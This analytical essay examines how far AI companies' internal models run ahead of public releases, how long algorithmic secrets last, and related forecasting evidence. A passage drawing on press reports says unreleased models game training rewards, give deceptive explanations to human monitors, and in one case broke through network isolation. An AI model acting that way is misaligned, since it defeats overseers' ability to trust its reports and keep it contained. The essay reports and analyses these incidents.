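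The March program used a similar approach but ran on 48 of Google's own specialised chips, rather than on more of the machines used in October. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the chips' combined power rating as roughly a quarter of the October cluster's.

Some people did expect the result. Brundage took the paper's figures on hardware and strength and extended them from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes. Between 8 and 280 graphics processors, AlphaGo gained about 54 points each time the number doubled. At that rate, going from two seconds to five minutes, a little over seven doublings, adds about 390 points and gives roughly 3,560, close to the 3,500 or so that Brundage read off his chart. He also knew that DeepMind was improving every part of the program and had hired Fan Hui to help, and he thought AlphaGo had a very good chance. His method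 was rough, and it assumed that the returns would hold, although the last increase in hardware had added only 28 points. It was still a better guide than the game records because it estimated how strong the program could become by March.

Secrecy and misjudgment are hard to separate as causes of the surprise. DeepMind didn't tell the professionals how much AlphaGo had improved, but it didn't hide that it was still working on the program. Lee assumed AlphaGo still played as it had five months earlier. That would have been a good assumption about a human opponent, because strong human players improve slowly.

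### Was progress sudden inside DeepMind?

Issawiki asks whether AlphaGo's strength also jumped inside the company, in which case even full disclosure would not have prevented the surprise.

The ratings suggest steady progress after October 2015, with no sign of one great leap. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months before the Lee match, or about 119 a month. About nine and a half months later, the Master version reached 4,858, a further gain of 1,119 points, or about 118 a month. Two intervals are too few to establish a constant pace, and DeepMind measured these ratings in its own tournament. Master's rating was also far above any human's. The best human player, Ke Jie, was at about 3,700 in October 2017, according to the World Economic Forum (2017).

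Individual ideas could still improve play a lot. When DeepMind compared network designs for AlphaGo Zero, switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Zero started from random play and, after 36 hours of training, overtook the version that had beaten Lee. It then won all 100 games against that version, running on one machine with four chips. An outsider receiving monthly ratings from DeepMind would have seen them rise sharply in some months.

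DeepMind has not published how many earlier attempts it made at a Go program or how strong they were, so nobody outside the company knows how the strength of its programs changed before October 2015. That period matters most for the claim that AlphaGo broke the trend.

### How many months can secrecy explain?

The January announcement and the March match surprised people for different reasons, so they need separate estimates.

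When DeepMind announced in January that its program had beaten a professional, it had known for 110 days, so announcing the result at once would have given everyone just under four months' more notice. DeepMind's previous paper on Go had come out in December 2014, 13 months before the announcement. If the company had published every experiment as it happened, outsiders would have gained at most 13 months, and probably much less, because the early experiments would have looked no more alarming than the move-prediction papers did. For someone who expected to wait ten years, secrecy therefore accounts for between 3% and 11% of the error. The rest comes from underrating methods that were already public and what a well-funded team could do with them.

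Secrecy explains more of the surprise in March. In the earlier model, the internal lead fell from 110 days to zero in the 42 days between the announcement and the first game against Lee, so the public saw 152 days of progress in 42. If AlphaGo improved by a steady 119 points a month, it would already have been rated about 3,570 in late January, slightly above Lee. If DeepMind had published that rating along with the October games, Lee would have had reason to expect a close match. His forecast missed up to five months of improvement, and just under four of those months had already passed, undisclosed, when DeepMind made its announcement.

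## How far ahead of public models are the systems inside AI companies?

DeepMind knew for 110 days that AlphaGo could beat a professional before it told the public. This delay is harder to measure for language models because developers complete them in stages, from pretraining to post-training and testing, and staff may use early versions throughout. Outsiders may also see a model's results months before they can use it. Until November 2026, anyone estimating the internal lead had to rely on the few dates that companies happened to mention. That month, METR published its findings from inside Anthropic, and OpenAI published a record of its pretraining that starts with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

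### Release delays from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks). It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months later, after testing the model and training it to behave better. ChatGPT came out during that period, in November 2022, and ran on a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

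Some people used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it. Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023, but it did not confirm until GPT-4's release day that the chatbot had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks.

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the models in the company's labs were not far ahead of those the public could use for free. Three months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Early results from this type of system had convinced Pachocki in mid-2023, about fourteen months before the release. Murati may still have been right about finished models, since a laboratory can have a promising method for a year before it has a system that beats its own products. But her remark was a poor guide to what would come next, because it did not cover research that had not yet become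 a model.

By 2025 the delays were a subject of policy debate. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, describes it as normal and desirable for a model to spend months inside a company for safety tests and refinement. Its main example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025 and that the public would not be able to use for months. OpenAI announced the result itself, so the capability was known almost at once, although the model and the method stayed inside the company. The essay warns that the gap could widen as models become more useful for AI research, but does not estimate its size.

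### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data and redacted much of the evidence before publication.

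Besides Model 2, which Anthropic finished training in July, METR identified two newer unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 was three to four months old, Model 3 one to three months, and Model 4 two months at most. These ages are only a rough guide to the internal lead. It could be longer, because all three models were still unreleased, or shorter, because Anthropic had released other models since July and one of those may come close to Model 2.

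METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic therefore made as much progress in twelve months as it would previously have made in about 23 (18 to 34 across the confidence interval). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as equating the past year's progress on benchmarks with that of October 2023 to October 2025.

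METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster. The speedup must therefore have another source, such as better methods or data, which developers have the most reason to hide. METR attributes most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but is very uncertain about this.

METR's overall estimate is less precise than the benchmark figure. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Members of its team disagreed even after seeing the internal evidence.

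METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, includes possible errors in both directions. The index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, and models may have improved less on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If the company's normal pace were 20% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models do in the real world.

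The baseline is probably the most serious of these problems, because a different baseline could make the acceleration smaller even if every recent measurement is right. Anthropic may also have had a motive to show rapid progress, since investors tend to like it and the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

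### What could an outsider have concluded?

Someone who saw only public models could still think the year's progress came in a single jump with Mythos. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported at the time that Anthropic had announced the model in April 2026 and opened it to roughly 50 partners.

Observers disagreed even about the size of that step. Some analysts placed Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. The writer Benjamin Todd noted that on Anthropic's version of the index, it looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter on his post replied that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that in one chart the data had been converted to Epoch AI's scale so that readers could compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Both readings could be right, because Mythos could be a large jump for Anthropic and still be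 on trend for the industry if rivals were ahead.

In the spring, it would have been very hard to tell a single jump from a lasting change of pace. If Mythos put Anthropic 3.8 months ahead of its old trend and the old pace then resumed, the company would still have been 3.8 months ahead in April. A steady pace of 1.9 times the old one since October 2025 would have put it 5.4 months ahead, less than two months more. By October 2026, the two scenarios differ by seven months, because the steady pace puts Anthropic almost 11 months ahead and the single jump leaves it at 3.8. Models trained in the summer and autumn could settle the question, and Anthropic had kept three of those to itself.

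Data from other companies would not have helped much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. But reasoning models had been on the market since 2024, and Epoch AI's later fit shows the best public models improving at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024. A reader who accepted both findings would have expected 2026 to look much like 2025. Informed people expected something close to that. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

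Outsiders could have done better by reading Anthropic's documents. About six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's own figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Over a year, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 equals 2.4 months of progress at the old pace, and it is well within METR's margin of error. Anyone who trusted Anthropic's figures could therefore have known about most of the measured acceleration before METR reported it, and the newest hidden models changed the estimate only moderately.

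### OpenAI's record of its pretraining

OpenAI's disclosure covers a longer period but measures something narrower. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote for OpenAI in November 2026, gives log-perplexity figures for the company's models. He wants developers to use log-perplexity to agree on limits to development.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model's error there is −ln *p*, and log-perplexity is the average error over all *N* tokens in the test text:

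log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perfect prediction would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. The table converts OpenAI's figures to percentages in the same way, assuming natural logarithms, which are standard. These percentages are geometric averages.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
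| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to solve important ones. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Even if a developer published its log-perplexity on the day it finished pretraining, both outsiders and the developer would therefore still have to guess at the model's capabilities.

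As thezvi reads OpenAI's chart, scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, with a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further one between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and almost all of the 0.15 drop came in 2026.

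OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investments in computing power, and less to automation. In METR's account of Anthropic, by contrast, training compute did not grow faster than before. If both accounts are right, the two companies sped up for partly different reasons, and some of OpenAI's gain came from larger computers, which are much harder to hide than an algorithm.

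Log-perplexity can miss large gains in capability. It barely moved for OpenAI's models between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5, released fifteen months later, yet their score on Epoch AI's index rose from 128.8 to 150. The improvement came from post-training, above all from reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Someone who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed the main advance of those years, but would have been among the few outsiders to notice the change in 2026.

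The measurements themselves may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the old method, and models from GPT-4o onwards use the new one. If the new tokens are longer, a model has to predict more text at each step, so its score gets worse even if the model is just as good. With tokens 5% longer, GPT-4's score of 0.91 would become about 0.96. Models might therefore have improved somewhat during the flat stretch. The change cannot explain the fall in 2026, since it happened two years earlier.

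A more worrying possibility is that the test text is too small or too unusual. It comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, and the company admits it held out little data for testing. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Because the text is code, some of the fall could also reflect better training on code rather than better prediction in general. OpenAI prefers this data set because its researchers rely on it most to judge their own progress. That is a reasonable argument for using it inside the company, but it doesn't settle whether the data set is a good measure for anyone else.

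For comparison, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same text with the same tokens and got 0.819, which it describes as similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies using other tokens measure the error per byte of text.

The chart shows that OpenAI had a better base model than GPT-6.2 within days of releasing GPT-6.2, so it had some lead. None of this evidence shows how many months that lead was, which would require knowing when OpenAI finished training the newer model. A base model also needs post-training before anyone knows what it can do.

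### Testimony from employees

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported what more than two dozen people said about the models inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, these people described systems that learn to game their training rewards and give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. People inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

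More than two dozen employees is a lot for a story of this kind, so outright invention is unlikely. But they are unnamed, so readers can't tell how many had worked with the models and how many had heard about them from colleagues. Alarmed employees are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. The summaries contain no test scores or training dates, and "more capable than anything released" would be true of almost any company's next model. The report adds little to METR's data as evidence about the size of the lead. It is better evidence that staff think their ability to control the models is falling behind.

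Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and its library Mathlib said that they had formally checked it. A verified proof is unusually good evidence of a hidden capability because outsiders can confirm the result without access to the model. It doesn't show how much of the work Claude did or whether the model is safe.

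The companies confirmed specific delays but not a general halt. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report includes no response from executives to the allegation that they would put profit before safety. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 a week earlier, so at least some of its recent progress was still reaching the public.

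A few outsiders had already had access to internal models at more than these two companies. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from AI agents, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This narrowed the gap between the companies' internal models and those METR could examine, but it did little for people who had only public models to go on.

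### Why a model stays inside

The known delays, ordered by start date, do not form a trend. They are measured from different starting points, and the latest models were not yet public when METR published.

| System | When the developer had it | When outsiders saw what it could do | Wait for public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | February–March 2023 | About 7 months |
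| OpenAI's reasoning models | Early results mid-2023 | September 2024 | About 14 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended July 2026 | Scores in November 2026 | More than 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training ended August–September 2026 | Scores in November 2026 | More than 1 month |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training ended September–October 2026 | Scores in November 2026 | Still running; at most 2 months by then |

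A short delay can now hide more progress than a long one did in 2022. GPT-4's seven-month delay amounted to fewer than 5 ECI points at the rate typical before April 2024, which was 8 points a year. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the later rate of 15 points a year, a delay of three to four months amounts to between 7 and 10 points. This comparison is rough because it applies METR's ratio to Epoch AI's scale.

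How the delay ends depends on why the company is waiting. GPT-4 was unfinished for much of the seven months before its release because OpenAI was still doing post-training, which every model needs. If post-training takes about as long each time, the lead stays constant and releases continue at the ordinary pace.

Safety problems make the wait less predictable. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It also stopped training and evaluating its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Postponing a release while research continues puts internal models further ahead of public ones. Pausing training, or delaying a stage of pretraining as Anthropic did for security reasons,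 also holds back internal progress, so the public has less to catch up on later.

It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company is holding back a model because of cost or safety. Anthropic held Mythos back because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws, but Big Technology asked whether talk of danger might be covering for a shortage of the computing power needed to serve everyone, and whether "most dangerous" had become a way of advertising "most powerful". A shortage would normally ease as the developer builds more data centres or makes the model cheaper to run, and the public would then get the capability without any new discovery.

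Greater computing power can give AI companies a lead even when everyone has the same model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that companies can use something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That figure is clearly rough, but a developer can run many copies of a model on one problem for weeks, and few customers could afford to test what that would achieve.

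Of the reasons to withhold a model, commercial secrecy is the most likely to make hidden progress accumulate, because the motive gets stronger as the model improves. AI Frontiers asks why a company would sell rivals a tool that speeds up its own research. The example available in 2025 was a modest one, an internal coding assistant for Google's engineers that was trained on the company's own data and would have been of limited use to anyone else. A model that does AI research well would be worth much more to its owner if it were not sold. There is little evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has held back a general-purpose model mainly for this reason, and both still depend on selling access. But if either adopted the proposal to keep its strongest models for internal use, it would gain the same advantage over its rivals whether its reason was safety or profit, and the lead would have no planned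 end.

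## How long do algorithmic secrets last?

A laboratory's hidden advances accumulate only while nobody else finds them. Suppose each improvement stays private for *L* months and then becomes common knowledge. If research proceeds at a steady pace, the laboratory's stock of secrets stops growing after the first *L* months, because each month's new secrets only replace the ones that have reached age *L*. The stock then equals the pace of improvement times *L*, and it grows further only if research speeds up or secrets last longer.

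### How methods get out

Many developers have published their methods. Google researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text. A study cited in Epoch AI's essay on software progress attributes most of the efficiency gain since the LSTM to these two changes, so the largest gains it identified were published in papers.

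In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders report that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. They may have found the laws independently, since a company that trains models of many sizes can run the same comparison DeepMind did, or someone may have told them.

Staff take methods with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, although trade-secret law still applies to what they take. Staff also talk to people outside their company. Buck often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important proprietary information. He guesses that working at a frontier company would help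 him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That estimate covers information useful for AI safety. Most officials and academics are probably further behind, because he is unusually well connected.

When a company sells a product, rivals also learn that the problem has a solution, and the product's price, speed and style of answer help them guess what the solution is. They can also copy a model through distillation, which means asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Epoch AI's essay describes an early demonstration in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied, BERT, for 3% of the computing power.

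Distillation passes on abilities without revealing how the original developer produced them. Buck and Anders point out that a company that relies on it can be close behind on benchmarks and much further behind in method. Distillation is also hard to stop. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese firms in July 2026, within a week of the Chinese company Moonshot AI releasing its Kimi K3 model. Developers who object accuse the copiers of breaking their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters.

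### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's first reasoning model is the best-documented case of a valuable method that rivals reproduced.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Early results convince OpenAI's Pachocki that reasoning models will work |
| November 2023 | Rumours of a project called Q* reach the press |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a preview of its own reasoning model |
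| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its parameters and a paper on the method |

OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o1, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. But it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more training and more time to reason. Competitors therefore knew the main technique and that it worked.

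DeepSeek's recipe turned out to be fairly simple. The model writes a group of answers to a mathematics or programming problem, and software checks each one and assigns a reward *r*. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce the right answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones. DeepSeek's paper reports that this procedure alone, without worked examples to imitate, raised a base model's score on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a small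 set of readable examples at the start and more rounds of training afterwards.

The method stayed private for about a year and a half, from mid-2023 to January 2025, and for most of that time rivals had no product to study. After o1-preview came out, DeepSeek took ten weeks to show a preview and just over four months to publish the full method with R1. DeepSeek was already close, though, so its speed is weaker evidence than it seems that a demonstration soon leads rivals to the method. It had published the group-comparison technique in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, as a way to improve a mathematics model. Moonshot AI described a similar method in the same week as R1, which suggests that any strong team could have found the idea, although both companies had also seen o1.

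Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other developers already knew about the method.

R1 matched o1-preview on tests before it did in commercial use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open-weight models became good enough for such work only in mid-2026, with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a published recipe leaves out much of the work that makes a model reliable enough to sell.

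### The open-weight lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread, because most open-weight developers are outside the leading closed companies. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2026. An earlier estimate was three months.

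Other tests give different answers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same approach to cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists a test in which models interpret photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first commercial closed model that had scored at least as well on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

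| Test | Source | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| General capability, DeepSeek-R1 at release | Raschka | 130 days |
| General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, November 2026 | Raschka | 64 days |
| General capability, Amazon Ergo at release, December 2026 | Raschka | 175 days |

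Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones can depend heavily on the choice of test. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, just 71 days behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, measured by release date. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and treats the same Llama model as the one that caught up with the original GPT-4, which was then 16 months old.

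Four months may also be somewhat low for the ECI itself. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, which is more than six months of progress at 15 points a year. The two estimates probably differ because closed models advance in steps. If a lag is measured from the day a closed model first passes a given score, it starts later than the day a smooth trend line would have crossed that score. The lag also starts at release, so it leaves out any months the closed company spent using a method privately before then.

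Differences in computing power complicate the comparison further. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 on the ECI, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing power. Its methods and data would then look at least as efficient as OpenAI's had been, unless much of that efficiency came from distilling other companies' models.

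A widening lag could also come from differences in spending rather than longer-lasting secrets. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a rich developer with one on a fixed budget, and assume that both get every improvement in methods at once. Over time *t*, the poorer developer's effective compute grows as *a*ᵗ and the richer one's as *b*ᵗ, where *b* is larger than *a* because the richer one also keeps buying more hardware. On a test with a maximum score, both approach the maximum and the gap closes. On a scale that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the gap is proportional to *t* × (log *b* − log *a*), so it grows indefinitely. The ECI seems to behave more like the second kind of scale, so open-weight models could fall steadily further behind on it even without secrets if their developers have less money for hardware.

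### What is four months worth?

If better methods multiply efficiency by *r* each year, a developer whose methods are *m* months ahead has an advantage in effective compute of

*r*^(*m*/12)

A working range for *r* is 3 to 6, which lies inside the very wide interval in Epoch AI's essay. The last column uses the essay's best guess of 10.

| Lead in methods | Methods improve 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
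|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.2× |
| 18 months | 5.2× | 14.7× | 32× |
| 4 years | 81× | 1,296× | 10,000× |

A rival four months behind could make up the difference by using about twice as many chips. An 18-month gap, roughly how long OpenAI kept its reasoning method private, would be much harder to make up with extra chips. The calculation assumes that the leader kept every improvement from the whole period to itself. OpenAI kept one important method private while many others spread, so its advantage was probably smaller than the figure in the 18-month row.

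### How much of the lead is "secret sauce"?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure companies' private advantages directly. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation:

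ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

Here *y* is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing. The period effect is the improvement that everyone shares. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models do than others with the same compute from the same period, and the residual is what remains for each model. Dividing an effect by *β*, estimated at 0.79, and raising 10 to the result converts the effect into a multiple of compute.

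Shared progress increased compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. Efficiency also varied widely between developers, with DeepSeek using compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. At the frontier, though, compute explained most of the performance. The best model in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best in the first, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale, and summarise the frontier share as 80–90%.

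In the equation's units, compute added 2.9 to the gain between those two models, shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect added 0.3, while the residual subtracted 1.3. The negative residual means GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute and OpenAI's usual efficiency would predict. On these figures, OpenAI's advantage over Meta in private methods contributed very little to the gain.

The developer effect includes anything a company does well, secret or not, so "secret sauce" is a generous name for it. For example, Microsoft used synthetic text to train its small Phi models and published papers about the approach. The estimates for the companies most likely to have valuable secrets are also uncertain. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about 10 times that of small developers, but the standard error is so large that OpenAI could have no advantage at all. The compute figures for large closed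 models are outside estimates, although the main result holds without them.

The study's more serious limitation is that it includes only models released up to March 2025, so it can't detect a method that a company was using on unreleased systems. It also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't record how much compute they use when generating answers, and this excludes the most important secret of the period. When Mertens and colleagues put those models back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

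### Does METR's finding conflict with this?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This is compatible with the "80–90% compute" figure from Mertens and colleagues, because they explain the level that models had reached by early 2025, while METR explains a change of pace after October 2025. Compute can account for most of the progress by growing at a steady rate, even if something else caused the acceleration.

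However, each finding limits what can be concluded from the other. If compute had been supplying 80% of Anthropic's progress and kept contributing the same amount while the total pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, compute's share would fall to 42%. The contribution of everything else would have to rise more than fivefold, from 20% to 110% of the old total pace. Either methods and data started improving extraordinarily fast, or compute had mattered less at Anthropic than the study's average suggests. In both cases, the study's 80–90% figure for compute's share is a poor guide to Anthropic's progress in 2026, and private methods could matter more now than they did in the study's data.

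Some of that increase may have come from a method that was no longer secret. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later. METR attributes the second speedup mostly to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but the public data are too sparse to settle the question.

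If nostalgebraist is right, a lab can know a method without getting its full benefit. Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after o1-preview, but the company's trend did not steepen until late that year. The delay after that release would reflect practical knowledge that a published recipe omits, such as which problems to train on and how to keep a large training run stable. Such knowledge could stay secret much longer than the basic idea.

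### Secrets that lasted for years

Some secrets in cryptography have lasted longer. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the recipient publishes, and only the recipient can decrypt it. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

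Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's method the following year. Cocks's method therefore stayed secret for about four years, and Ellis's idea for six or seven. For the next two decades, GCHQ kept secret only that it had discovered them first.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that appear more often than they would by chance. These reveal information about the key. IBM researchers knew of the attack by 1974 and designed the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used American cipher, to resist it. The NSA also knew, and IBM agreed to keep the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, about 16 years later, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed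 the history in 1994.

The attack stayed secret even though IBM's defence against it was public in the cipher's substitution tables. Academics argued for years about why the designers had chosen those numbers. A method can stay secret for a long time even when its results are visible in a product.

Several things helped the agencies keep their secrets. Few people knew them, and those who did faced prosecution if they talked and seldom left for a competitor. GCHQ had no product to sell, so nobody outside saw that the problem had a solution. The academic field was also tiny in the early 1970s. After it grew, researchers independently discovered public-key cryptography within a few years and the attack somewhat later.

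AI companies meet few of these conditions. They have thousands of employees who can move between companies, they sell what they make, and several well-funded rivals work on the same problems and watch the same benchmarks. Four to eighteen months therefore seems a better guide to how long their secrets last than sixteen years.

Testing an idea about training AI can require a large data centre, a handicap that outside cryptographers such as Diffie and Hellman did not face. They needed little more than time to think. If an improvement works well only at large scale, a university group could try it and see nothing remarkable. The Transformer's advantage, for example, depends partly on scale. Only a handful of companies could rediscover such a method, so it might well stay secret for a long time.

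### Are laboratories publishing less?

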